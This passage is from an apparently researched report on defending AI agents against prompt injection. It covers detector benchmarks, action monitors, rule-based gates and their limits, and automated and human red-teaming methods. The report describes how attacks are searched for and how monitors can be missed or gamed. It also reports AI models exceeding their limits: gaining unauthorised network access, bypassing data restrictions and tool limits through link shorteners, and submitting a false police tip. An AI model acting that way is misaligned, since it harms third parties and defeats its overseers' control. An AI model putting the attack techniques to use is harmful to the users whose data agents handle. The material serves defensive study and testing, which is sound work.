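PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73% of AgentDojo's injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. In one task, it gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a tool output that only briefly confirmed a password update. Because some harmless outputs score as high as the attacks, raising the threshold until only 1% of harmless outputs are flagged also removes nearly all the true alarms. PIGuard's AUC of 0.83 on this set looks respectable but doesn't show that the detector is almost useless at a low false-alarm rate.

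A detector's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Liu measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With only fifteen detectors, neither figure is statistically significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible, but the evidence for one is too weak to justify choosing a detector by its rank on a different benchmark.

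False alarms were more consistent. The detectors' rankings by how often they flagged harmless tool outputs had a τ of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. False alarms on ordinary prose were a much poorer guide to false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30% of AgentDojo's tool outputs, so a company needs to test detectors on the output of its own tools. It can measure false alarms without any attacks, by collecting harmless outputs and counting how many each detector flags.

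Some detectors also missed most attacks in certain categories. BIPIA, for example, includes injections that contain instructions for a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector 39%, and every other approach at most 20%. The Qwen judge caught 1% of the injections that altered the answer to the user's own question. Its prompt covered only actions and tasks the user had not requested, so it might have caught more with a different prompt.

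The exact percentages are uncertain because one per cent of 585 harmless outputs is only about six, so a few odd items can move the threshold a long way. For the Llama judge on AgentDojo, the 95% interval runs from 27% to 75%. Liu also set each detector's threshold on the same items used for scoring, which inflates the detection rates. Every attack came from a published list, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would lower these rates, so they are upper bounds, like Fomin's.

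### Why scores don't carry over

Liu's explanation is that detectors work on text whose form resembles their training data. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Liu scored it only on BIPIA attacks not in that set, so PIGuard had not simply memorised them. But its training data included the same kinds of emails and tables, with attacks from the same source inserted in the same way.

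Another overlap between training and test attacks let Liu check whether PIGuard detects familiar wording better in a new setting. The attacks Liu placed in τ-bench came from a collection of 62, and PIGuard had seen 53 of those in training as short standalone prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with familiar attacks and 55.8% of those with unfamiliar ones. There is no sign that having seen the wording helped once the setting had changed, but the test is small because only nine attacks were unfamiliar.

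Horizon-Labs is a detector trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched five of its training sources and found none of the attacks from the three benchmarks, though the search would have missed paraphrases. Developers of most other detectors have not published enough for anyone to check for overlap. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks despite having no known overlap with them, which is good evidence that the form of the training data matters more than whether it includes known attacks.

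Another experiment with PIGuard supports this. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained the detector further on examples of the data it was meant to screen. Its F1 score, which combines the share of injections caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.52 to 0.94 after one pass through the examples. PIGuard could evidently do the task but had lacked suitable training data. But the test items came from the same collection as the new training data, so the retrained version might do as badly as before on another unfamiliar format.

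This can easily mislead people choosing detectors. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a November 2025 post by Mozilla.ai, compared several open detectors, and Liu reports that it rated PIGuard effective based on BIPIA's email and table tasks. PIGuard had been trained on those same kinds of input.

Fomin found a similar problem in classifiers that read activations. The usual way to test one is to pool many datasets, train on part of the pool and test on the rest. Fomin did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless texts, and got an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then withheld one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the withheld one, and the AUC fell to 0.912. On four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

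Pooling datasets makes the test too easy because many of them are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can label a text correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole drop, because disabling the ones he identified barely changed the results. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

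The averages obscure failures that would matter a great deal for an email assistant. When the training data included emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company whose staff mail became public, the classifier wrongly flagged under 1% of other Enron emails. When Fomin left Enron emails out of the training data, it wrongly flagged 17%. Detection rates also varied widely. On one set of attacks hidden in tool responses, the classifier caught 99% using one model's activations and none using another's.

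These results also cast some doubt on TaskTracker's AUC of 0.99. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested it on passages and instructions from new sources, but they built all their samples in much the same way, by inserting an instruction into a passage. TaskTracker could do worse on the records and web pages that agents read.

Operators can reduce false alarms by changing a detector's input. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records cut PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold from 20% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection. Labelling text as a tool result cut Sheltron's false-positive rate on τ-bench from 86% to 4%. These changes are easy to make, but they don't make up for unsuitable training data. Even without field names, PIGuard caught only 3% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

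### What a 1% false-positive rate means in use

Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 tool outputs a day and 10 of them contain injections. Its detector catches 82% of injections, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, and flags 1% of harmless outputs.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.82 = 8.2
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

The company gets about 108 alarms a day, of which about 8 are real, and the detector misses another two injections. So only one alarm in 13 is correct, even though the detector raises no alarm on 99% of harmless outputs. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, someone spends more than three and a half hours a day checking them.

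The general formula, where p is the share of outputs that contain an injection, is:

share of alarms that are real = (true-positive rate × p) ÷ (true-positive rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

One injection in a thousand is a high rate compared with what researchers have found in public. On GitHub, Nakibly and Babo found one attack in every 3.3 million items. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 33,000 false alarms for every attack it scanned. For half of the alarms in the company's example to be real, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

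Horizon-Labs may have a false-positive rate that low. At its default threshold, it flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs. But a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.9% would flag nothing in about one in twenty samples of that size, and Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of harmless outputs on τ-bench.

For users, the number of blocked tasks matters more than the number of alarms, and small error rates add up over a task. At a 1% false-positive rate with independent errors, the detector would block about 18% of tasks with 20 harmless outputs (1 − 0.99²⁰).

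In practice, false positives tend to cluster, because a detector that flags one harmless password confirmation will flag the next one too. AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 outputs on average. At PIGuard's false-positive rate of 29.5%, independent errors would block about 71% of tasks of that length, but PIGuard blocked 60%. Some of the difference is because tasks vary in length. Clustering reduces the number of blocked tasks, but it also means the same users keep getting blocked, and retrying doesn't help.

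Detectors also lower live agents' scores when there is no attack. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an agent running on GPT-4o-mini scored 65% on attack-free GitHub tasks with no defence, 30% with PIGuard and 5% with a ProtectAI detector. An operator who wants to wrongly block fewer than 1% of tasks with 20 outputs needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per output, again assuming independence. Confirming a rate that low would take about 6,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms, roughly four times as many outputs as Liu obtained from τ-bench.

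## What does monitoring an agent's actions add to screening its inputs?

Monitoring gives a company another chance to stop an attack, using evidence that most injection detectors don't have: the action the agent has requested, the steps that led to it and the user's original request. Some monitors have stopped nearly every attack on a benchmark, but most monitors also stop some harmless work. Those that use a language model can also add seconds of delay or thousands of tokens to a task.

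### The moment of forwarding

Suppose the detector misses the attacker's message. The assistant reads it, opens the user's tax document and requests a tool call that would email the document. The harness has not yet run the call, so the document has not been sent.

The user asked for a summary, which requires no outgoing mail, and the monitor can also check the recipient, whom the user never mentioned. The trajectory shows that the address first appeared in a stranger's email and that the assistant opened the tax document only after reading that email. An attacker can reword a message many times to get it past a detector, but stealing the document still requires an action that sends it somewhere.

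*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, argues that testing, too, should judge an agent's whole trajectory, because failures often come from how the agent's parts work together.

A monitor of tool calls cannot detect an attack that changes only the agent's written summary, for example by leaving out a deadline. Reading only the final reply is no substitute for monitoring actions, though, because an agent can carry out an attack without mentioning it.

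### Watching and blocking

A monitor can prevent the theft only if it can hold the outgoing message while it decides. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that a monitor prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

- Every action that has an effect passes through a checkpoint.
- The checkpoint handles actions one at a time, so that the monitor compares each one with what has actually happened so far.
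- The monitor rejects every unsafe action.
- A rejected action never runs, and neither does one that the monitor fails to judge, for example because it crashed.

The proof is by induction. Before the first action, nothing unsafe has happened. Each step keeps the record safe, because a blocked action has no effect and a released action has passed the check.

Most of the difficulty is in meeting the conditions. The first fails if the agent has another way to act, such as a command line from which it can send mail without using the mail tool. The third requires the monitor to recognise every unsafe action, which the designs below try to achieve.

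Ferrando also distinguishes an attempt from its effect. Suppose the agent must never request an unapproved transfer. A single blocked attempt breaks this rule permanently, so a monitor that blocks whenever the rule is broken will reject everything the agent does afterwards, including sending mail the user wants sent. The monitor can avoid this by checking whether the current request is acceptable given the actions that have actually been carried out.

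### Fixed rules for tool calls

The simplest monitor is a list of rules that ordinary software checks before each tool call. A rule can ban a tool, restrict its arguments (mail may go only to the user's contacts) or depend on earlier steps (no outgoing mail after the agent has opened a private file). The software applies them without a language model, so hidden text cannot make it allow a call that the rules forbid.

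Ferrando tested two rule-based monitors on an agent that responds to computer incidents. One required a recent approval and a recent backup before the agent made a risky repair, and blocked reports labelled as secret. The other checked where the agent sent its reports and searched their text for a particular secret. In seven scripted runs, the agent made 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. All six unsafe requests went through with no monitor, two went through with either monitor alone, and none went through with both. The monitors blocked no safe requests.

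In a second test, one monitor made errors when information was withheld from it. Without a record of which incident an approval belonged to, it accepted approval for one incident as permission to report on another. Without access to approvals made outside one part of the system, it blocked both legitimate reports. In separate timing tests, a single monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call and eight added about 0.9, but these monitors returned an answer immediately without analysing anything. Scripts chose the actions in the main tests, so the results show that the blocking works but not how often a real agent would make requests that the rules don't cover.

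### What can be proved about rules

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves what some rules can guarantee regardless of what the attacker writes. But useful agents disclose private information by design. An assistant that answers meeting requests reveals the user's calendar to whoever asks, so a ban on all disclosure would prevent it from doing this task.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attack lets someone distinguish two possible values of the user's private data, some message to the reference agent would also let them distinguish those two values. This guarantee is limited because it considers only two values at a time. Suppose the reference agent tells people whether they have guessed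 a secret number correctly. Any two numbers can then be distinguished by guessing one of them, so the agent would count as relatively secure even if an injection made it reveal the whole number at once.

The main result concerns a rule that Dongol calls a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could call. Dongol proves that every plan is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. In one example, an agent looks up the user's account number and then summarises an email. A hidden instruction tells it to fetch a web page whose address contains the number, which would reveal the number to whoever runs the site. With the fence, the agent loses its web tool when it reads the email, so the monitor denies the request.

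To prevent two kinds of leak, the fence has to come before the agent first reads untrusted content. If the agent gives up its sending tool only after reading both the email and a secret, an injected call can send the secret first. If it gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, it can still leak private data remembered from an earlier session.

An email assistant with this fence can't reply to a message it has read. Dongol's definition does not count this as a loss, because the reference agent can't reply either. Even a monitor that denies every call would count as secure, so a company has to measure separately how many tasks its agent can still complete.

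Human approval can restore some of the lost usefulness if it covers only the exact message the user approved. If approving a reply instead lets the next outgoing email through whatever it contains, an injected call can use up that approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the real reply. With exact approval, an injected call gets through only when it is identical to the approved reply. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data matched the reply.

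Dongol checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, software for verifying mathematics. The proofs assume that a trusted planner fixes the sequence of steps before the agent reads anything untrusted, and that each injection adds a single tool call. They therefore don't cover agents whose model chooses every call, as in the ordinary agent loop. Removing the mail tool still prevents such an agent from using it, but the theorem does not rule out leaks by other routes. The theorem also covers only leaks, so it does not apply to an injection that makes the assistant delete the user's mail.

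Rules about where data may go can also miss harmful content. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWatcher* that a rule restricting recipients won't stop an attacker who keeps the same recipient but adds a phishing advertisement to the message. Detecting the advertisement requires some judgement about what the message means. An attacker who knows the rules can also look for harmful actions that they allow.

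### A cheap gate and a language-model auditor

A language model can supply that judgement, but having one review every step is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, October 2026) proposes using rules to decide which actions to review. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command containing a certain pattern. Others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out.

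When a rule matches, the system holds the action and sends it to an auditor, here Claude Sonnet 5.5. The auditor receives the user's task, the most recent steps and a description of the rules that matched, and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, then blocks the pending action and terminates the agent. The auditor sees only shortened versions of long web pages and command logs, so it may have to judge an action without seeing the hidden instruction that caused it.

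Another language model writes the rules and the auditor's instructions. It starts with one rule that sends every action with an outside effect to the auditor. It then studies the harmful runs that the system missed and the harmless ones it flagged, and proposes changes. The system keeps a change only if it raises this score:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (audit cost ÷ original audit cost)

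After five rounds, the system caught 95% of the harmful runs used for tuning, flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones and used 46% of the original tokens. Its score was 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.046 = 0.829.

Zhang and colleagues then tested it on 149 recorded runs of office tasks that they had not used to tune it. Of these runs, 81 were harmful.

| Actions sent to the auditor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Tokens per run |
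|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Those chosen by the gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Those chosen by the gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The tuned gate reduced token use by 69% but missed some attacks that the full audit caught. In five of the ten runs that only the full audit flagged, the gate had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log recorded only by number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked.

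The detection rate of 72.8% also depends on Zhang and colleagues' decision to count refusals as detections. The auditor's provider runs its own safety system, which sometimes refused to process a record containing harmful material, and 14 of the 59 detections were based only on such a refusal. Without them, the rate could be as low as 55.6%. Blocking on a refusal is a sensible precaution, but harmless tasks can also trigger refusals.

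The lower false-alarm rate is even less certain, because it rests on a drop from eight flagged runs to four, out of 68. On a separate validation set, tuning doubled the rate from 12.1% to 24.2%. These figures don't measure protection against prompt injection specifically, because harm in this benchmark could also come from malicious user requests or careless work.

Zhang and colleagues got better results in two simulations of their own. In the first, an outside attacker tried to get a group of agents to reveal a secret key. In the second, a compromised agent tried to get another agent to destroy stored data. For each simulation, they recorded ten attack runs and ten harmless runs, then replayed them through the monitor. It flagged all 20 attack runs at the harmful action and none of the harmless runs. It used 82% fewer audit tokens than a full audit in the first simulation and 86% fewer in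 the second.

These results show that the parts work together, but they are weak evidence about detection rates elsewhere. Even if the ten attack runs in one simulation were independent samples, a monitor that catches only 74% of attacks would catch all ten about one time in twenty. The runs are ten versions of the same attack, which makes them even weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations and testing the monitor against attackers who know about it. Most of the token savings came from harmless runs, which contained little that would trigger the gate to call the auditor. A company whose agents routinely delete data or use keys would probably save less, and the 69% reduction on office tasks is the better guide.

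### Tracing an action to the passage behind it

An auditor that reads only recent steps can miss an instruction the agent read much earlier. Wang and colleagues' AgentWatcher searches everything the agent has retrieved to find the text that contributed most to its latest action. It uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how strongly it draws on one token when processing another.

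AgentWatcher runs a model on the user's request, the retrieved text and the proposed action. For each token of retrieved text, it averages the attention weights from the action's tokens. It then finds the ten-token stretch with the highest average and keeps it along with the 150 tokens before and the 50 after. It keeps the surrounding text because a model often gathers information about a sentence at a token such as the full stop, so the highest weights may fall just outside the instruction that prompted the action. AgentWatcher repeats the search to get three passages, or about 630 tokens.

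A second model receives these passages, the user's task, the proposed action and rules about what counts as an injection. One rule, for example, allows instructions the agent needs to follow to complete the user's task. The model returns a short reason, a verdict and a copy of any injection it finds.

When the agent runs on a closed model, the attention weights have to come from another model. AgentWatcher used an 8-billion-parameter open model to find the passages, and still kept the attack success rate on AgentDojo to at most 1% for each of seven agent models, several of them closed. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 22% to 1% or less, and the share of attack-free tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%.

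The comparison with an input detector is clearest on WASP, a benchmark for web agents. With no defence, the agent completed 99% of harmless tasks and 31% of attacks succeeded. With PIGuard, the input detector, 13% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 8% of harmless tasks. With AgentWatcher, 2% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed as many harmless tasks as it did with no defence. AgentWatcher's developers ran these tests themselves, but a gap that large suggests that the request and the action are valuable evidence.

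The search for passages contributed less than the system's name suggests. When Wang and colleagues gave the second model all the retrieved text instead, attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded at most 1% of the time. The search helped more on some long documents. On one set of programming tasks, it reduced the success rate of a simple attack from 10% to 3%.

AgentWatcher performed worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which harmless content often contains instructions that the agent needs. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of tasks when there was no attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some loss of task completion is hard to avoid when harmless and malicious instructions look alike.

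Each check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Checking 30 tool calls would add about four minutes to a task, so Wang and colleagues recommend running AgentWatcher only on risky actions. A coding agent could read files and run tests unchecked, but be checked before it used credentials or published code. An eight-second delay before the email assistant sent a message would often be acceptable.

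### Predicting danger from past runs

A monitor can also intervene before the agent requests anything harmful, if similar runs have often gone wrong. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, describe a system that learns from recorded trajectories. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the agent has opened a private file. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities:

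P(next state | current state) = (observed moves + 1) ÷ (visits to the current state + number of possible next states)

The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it never appeared in the records.

Take an invented case in which an agent has just read an untrusted web page. It opens a private file next with probability 0.2. If it does, it sends the file out with probability 0.3, and there is no other way for the file to leak. The risk of a leak is then:

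- after reading the page: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- after opening the file: 0.3

If the operator allows a risk of up to 0.1, the monitor lets the agent continue after it reads the page but stops it once it has opened the file, before it requests the transfer.

But by the monitor's estimate, 70% of the runs it stops at that point would have ended harmlessly. A monitor that held the outgoing message would also prevent the leak, without interrupting those runs. Prediction is therefore more useful when waiting until the last step would be too late to prevent the harm, as when a car no longer has time to brake.

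Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on physical dangers in a driving simulator and with simulated household agents, but not on prompt injection. For each household task, they learned the probabilities from 30 recorded runs of an agent using GPT-4o-mini. The monitor then stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Response, and the risk that triggers it | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
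|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop above 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop above 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop above 0.3 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop above 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn above 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

With a limit of 0.1, stopping the agent made it safe mostly by preventing it from finishing any task. Warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness. After a prompt injection, though, a warning would rely on the same model that had just followed the attacker's instructions to heed it.

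In the driving tests, which used a conventional driving system and no language model, ProbGuard predicted every violation. With a risk limit of 0.7, it raised no false alarms on the safe runs, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. It raised false alarms on 75% of safe runs when the limit was lowered to 0.5, and on all of them at 0.3. Delay was a smaller problem. With its calculations stored in advance, ProbGuard added less than 50 milliseconds per decision for household agents and about 100 milliseconds in the driving tests.

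The method assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, so the estimates will be wrong if the states leave out an important fact. For example, if they did not record whether a page was untrusted, the estimate would average safe and dangerous visits together. An injected instruction can also make the agent far more likely to open and send a file than it was in the recorded runs, so a monitor that learned only from ordinary use would underestimate the risk. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee on the accuracy of their household models would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs, instead of 30.

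### Alert fatigue and late detection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

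Human review works only if there are few enough alarms for reviewers to take each one seriously. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, one of which is an attack, and the monitor performs as the tuned gate did on office tasks. It would flag about 59 harmless tasks a day, and only about one alarm in 82 would be real. Reviewers who see that many false alarms tend to dismiss them without much thought, which is called alert fatigue. An alarm from the monitor also takes longer to check than one from a detector, because the reviewer has to follow what the agent was doing.

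Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large the task of reviewing agent records can get. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, after a configuration error connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Anthropic used Claude to review those, which would have taken one person working full time more than 75 years at one minute per record.

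That search found no further incidents as serious, but an earlier search had missed a set of records, so Anthropic did not find an incident from January 2026 until August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by the end of August the company had deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After agents in one of its own security tests acted against real people, AISI also began monitoring its evaluations as they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

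In October, Anthropic disclosed an incident that it had been slow to detect and that involved no hacking. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a false tip. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

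No attacker had misled the model. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not mention forms in general. Rules copied from those instructions would have had the same gap. Comparing the action with the request might not have helped much either, because the request was to try things on web pages. A rule that held every form submission for approval would have stopped the tip, but it would also have interrupted many harmless tests.

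Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

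Detecting a harmful action late matters least when someone can reverse it. An operator can restore an edited file from a backup but can't recall a tax document emailed to a stranger. It therefore makes sense for a monitor to check outgoing messages, payments, permanent deletions and form submissions before they take effect, and to check reading and drafting afterwards.

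## How do red teams attack an agent they can only query, and what have they found?

Red teams use trial and error to attack an agent they can only query. They plant text where the agent will read it, see what the agent does, and change the wording. Attackers working this way succeeded against every model in two large public contests. In the more recent contest, 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final reply hid the attack from the user.

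### The attack cycle

In a black-box attack, the attacker writes a hostile text, gets the agent to read it during an ordinary task, scores the result, then revises the text and repeats. An attacker can practise against the email assistant using their own account. The attack has worked if the tax document arrives at the outside address. Otherwise, the attacker rewords the message and tries again.

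Human red-teamers can learn a lot from a single failed attack. If the assistant warns about a suspicious message, the attacker knows that the disguise failed and can try another. But people are slow, and skilled red-teamers are expensive.

An automated search keeps a pool of attack texts, uses a language model to vary them, and tests mostly variants of the texts that scored well. It can run continuously, but its only feedback is the score from each test.

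Developers can also train a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when an attack succeeds. Anthropic uses one called Shade, made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human experts. In Anthropic's coding tests, Shade practised on earlier models before attacking the newest ones, so its results may understate what it could do after practising on the newest models.

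OpenAI has its own attacker model, GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, an average of 3.77% succeeded. Some developers also give their attacker models information that no outsider can get, such as the target's reasoning.

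### Searching when the only feedback is success or failure

In *AGENTVIGIL*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) automated the search for attacks that work on an agent. The attacker can use the agent as a customer would and can change something the agent reads, such as a product review, but learns only whether each attack worked. AgentVigil adapts fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many varied inputs to see which ones break it.

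The difficulty is that most attempts fail, and a bare failure gives no hint of whether the attack came close. AgentVigil gets around this by testing each text on many tasks, which turns a yes or no into a success rate. The search runs as follows:

1. Collect attack templates from earlier research and other sources, with blanks for the user's task and the attacker's goal, and test them.
2. Choose a promising template from the pool.
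3. Have a small language model shorten it, expand it, rephrase it, write something similar or combine it with another template.
4. Test the new version on a sample of tasks. Its score is its success rate plus a bonus for breaking tasks that no earlier template had broken.
5. Add it to the pool and go back to step 2.

If the search always chose the template with the best score in step 2, it would keep polishing one idea and miss better ones. AgentVigil therefore uses a standard rule called UCB1, which adds a bonus for templates it has rarely tried:

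priority = average score + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the total number of trials so far, n is the number of trials of this template and its descendants, and c sets how much weight exploration gets. Suppose one template has averaged 0.5 over 20 trials and another 0.3 over two. With c = 0.5, their priorities are about 0.70 and 0.92, so the search tries the lower-scoring but less-tested template next.

Wang, Siu and colleagues ran AgentVigil's search on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the agent. The benchmark's handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of tasks, while AgentVigil reached 71% after ten rounds of three new prompts each. On VWA-adv, a benchmark of web tasks, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 36% to 70%.

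Some of these gains came from AgentVigil's starting templates rather than from the search. Before any search, the templates succeeded on 63% of AgentDojo tasks, which accounts for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained. On VWA-adv they reached 54%, so about half the gain there came from the search. The starting templates also affected how far the search could get, since progress stopped after about four rounds when the researchers began with AgentDojo's handwritten attacks instead.

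They then tried the five highest-scoring prompts from each search on tasks the search had not used. A task counted as broken if any of the five worked.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Handwritten attacks | AgentVigil's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini (searched against) | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
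| VWA-adv | GPT-4o (searched against) | 44% | 59% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% |
| VWA-adv | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 50% | 67% |
| VWA-adv | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The prompts worked well on new tasks but unevenly on new models. They did worse than the handwritten attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both benchmarks and against GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Wang, Siu and colleagues suspect that simpler prompts work better on Claude. The 4% is weak evidence that Claude was safe, because nobody ran the search against it, and on VWA-adv the handwritten attacks succeeded against it more often than against any other model in the table.

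Defences lowered AgentVigil's success rate on AgentDojo, at least against prompts developed without those defences in place. A ProtectAI detector cut the rate from 71% to 25%, and repeating the user's request after every tool call cut it to 12%. An attacker could rerun the search with the defence switched on, which would be a harder test of the defence.

The researchers also placed prompts from the VWA-adv search in a customer review on their own copy of a shopping site. A user asked the agent to find a screen protector and list certain reviewers, a task of more than ten steps. The agent read the review and went to the web address the attacker had chosen. Posting the review required only an ordinary customer account.

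### Finding out where an injection can get in

A company also needs to know which of its agent's sources could carry an injection to the model. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed at Google for this purpose. Unlike AgentVigil, which rewrites the attacker's text, PI-Hunter leaves that text in place and rewrites the user's request, looking for ordinary-seeming requests that make the agent fetch the text and show it.

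PI-Hunter lists the agent's tools and picks out those that return outside content, such as email, calendar entries and web pages. It then writes and runs requests aimed at each of these tools. Another language model checks the trajectories for signs of an injection, and PI-Hunter revises the requests, for example by asking for more items or for their full text. Once it finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that source or instruction so that it searches elsewhere in later rounds.

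In one example, PI-Hunter's first request, for a list of files and any project events in the calendar, turned up nothing. After several revisions, the request used a range of search terms and called for every matching calendar entry in full. The agent then printed an event containing a hidden instruction to forward an email. A company that had screened only its incoming mail would have learned that it needed to screen the calendar too.

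He et al. tested PI-Hunter on benchmarks where they knew which sources contained injections. For comparison, they had a language model play the user and talk freely with the agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent on AgentDojo and injections from AgentVigil, PI-Hunter found 83.4% of the compromised sources, compared with 25.5% for the free conversation. PI-Hunter recovered the exact text of 82.4% of the planted instructions, and the free conversation recovered 43.6%. About 80% of the sources PI-Hunter named were compromised.

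The advantage was smaller with other models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, PI-Hunter found 68.1% of the compromised sources, compared with 51.6%, and 57.0% of the instructions, compared with 49.6%. Much of the benefit came from aiming requests at particular sources. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, PI-Hunter found 48% of the compromised sources when it started from targeted requests and 19% when it started from general ones.

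PI-Hunter also works on agents that already have a defence. When PIGuard screened the tool outputs, PI-Hunter recovered 19% of the instructions, down from 49% without a defence, and the free conversation recovered none. A company could use the recovered instructions as a list of what its detector misses.

None of these figures are attack success rates, because PI-Hunter gets the agent to display an injection, and an agent can quote a hostile instruction without obeying it. Some of its rewritten requests are also unlike anything an honest user would write, such as a request to treat whatever the agent finds as overriding its earlier instructions. PI-Hunter also needs more than black-box access, because it reads the agent's trajectories and tool descriptions and changes the agent to block what it has found. It is therefore suited to a company testing its own product. It uses a modest number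 of queries. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on AgentDojo, the type of attack that needed the most queries took an average of 127 per run.

### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

Search programs start from attacks that people have already invented, so much of the best evidence comes from contests among human attackers. Gray Swan ran the larger of its two contests from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers as sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants broke every model in every scenario.

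Each agent had a set of simulated tools and a written policy to follow. Participants tried to make the agents break these policies, without knowing which model they were attacking. In one scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and had to avoid revealing any patient's records to another patient. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, which participants could appeal to human experts at the British and American government institutes.

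The contest included both direct and indirect attacks.

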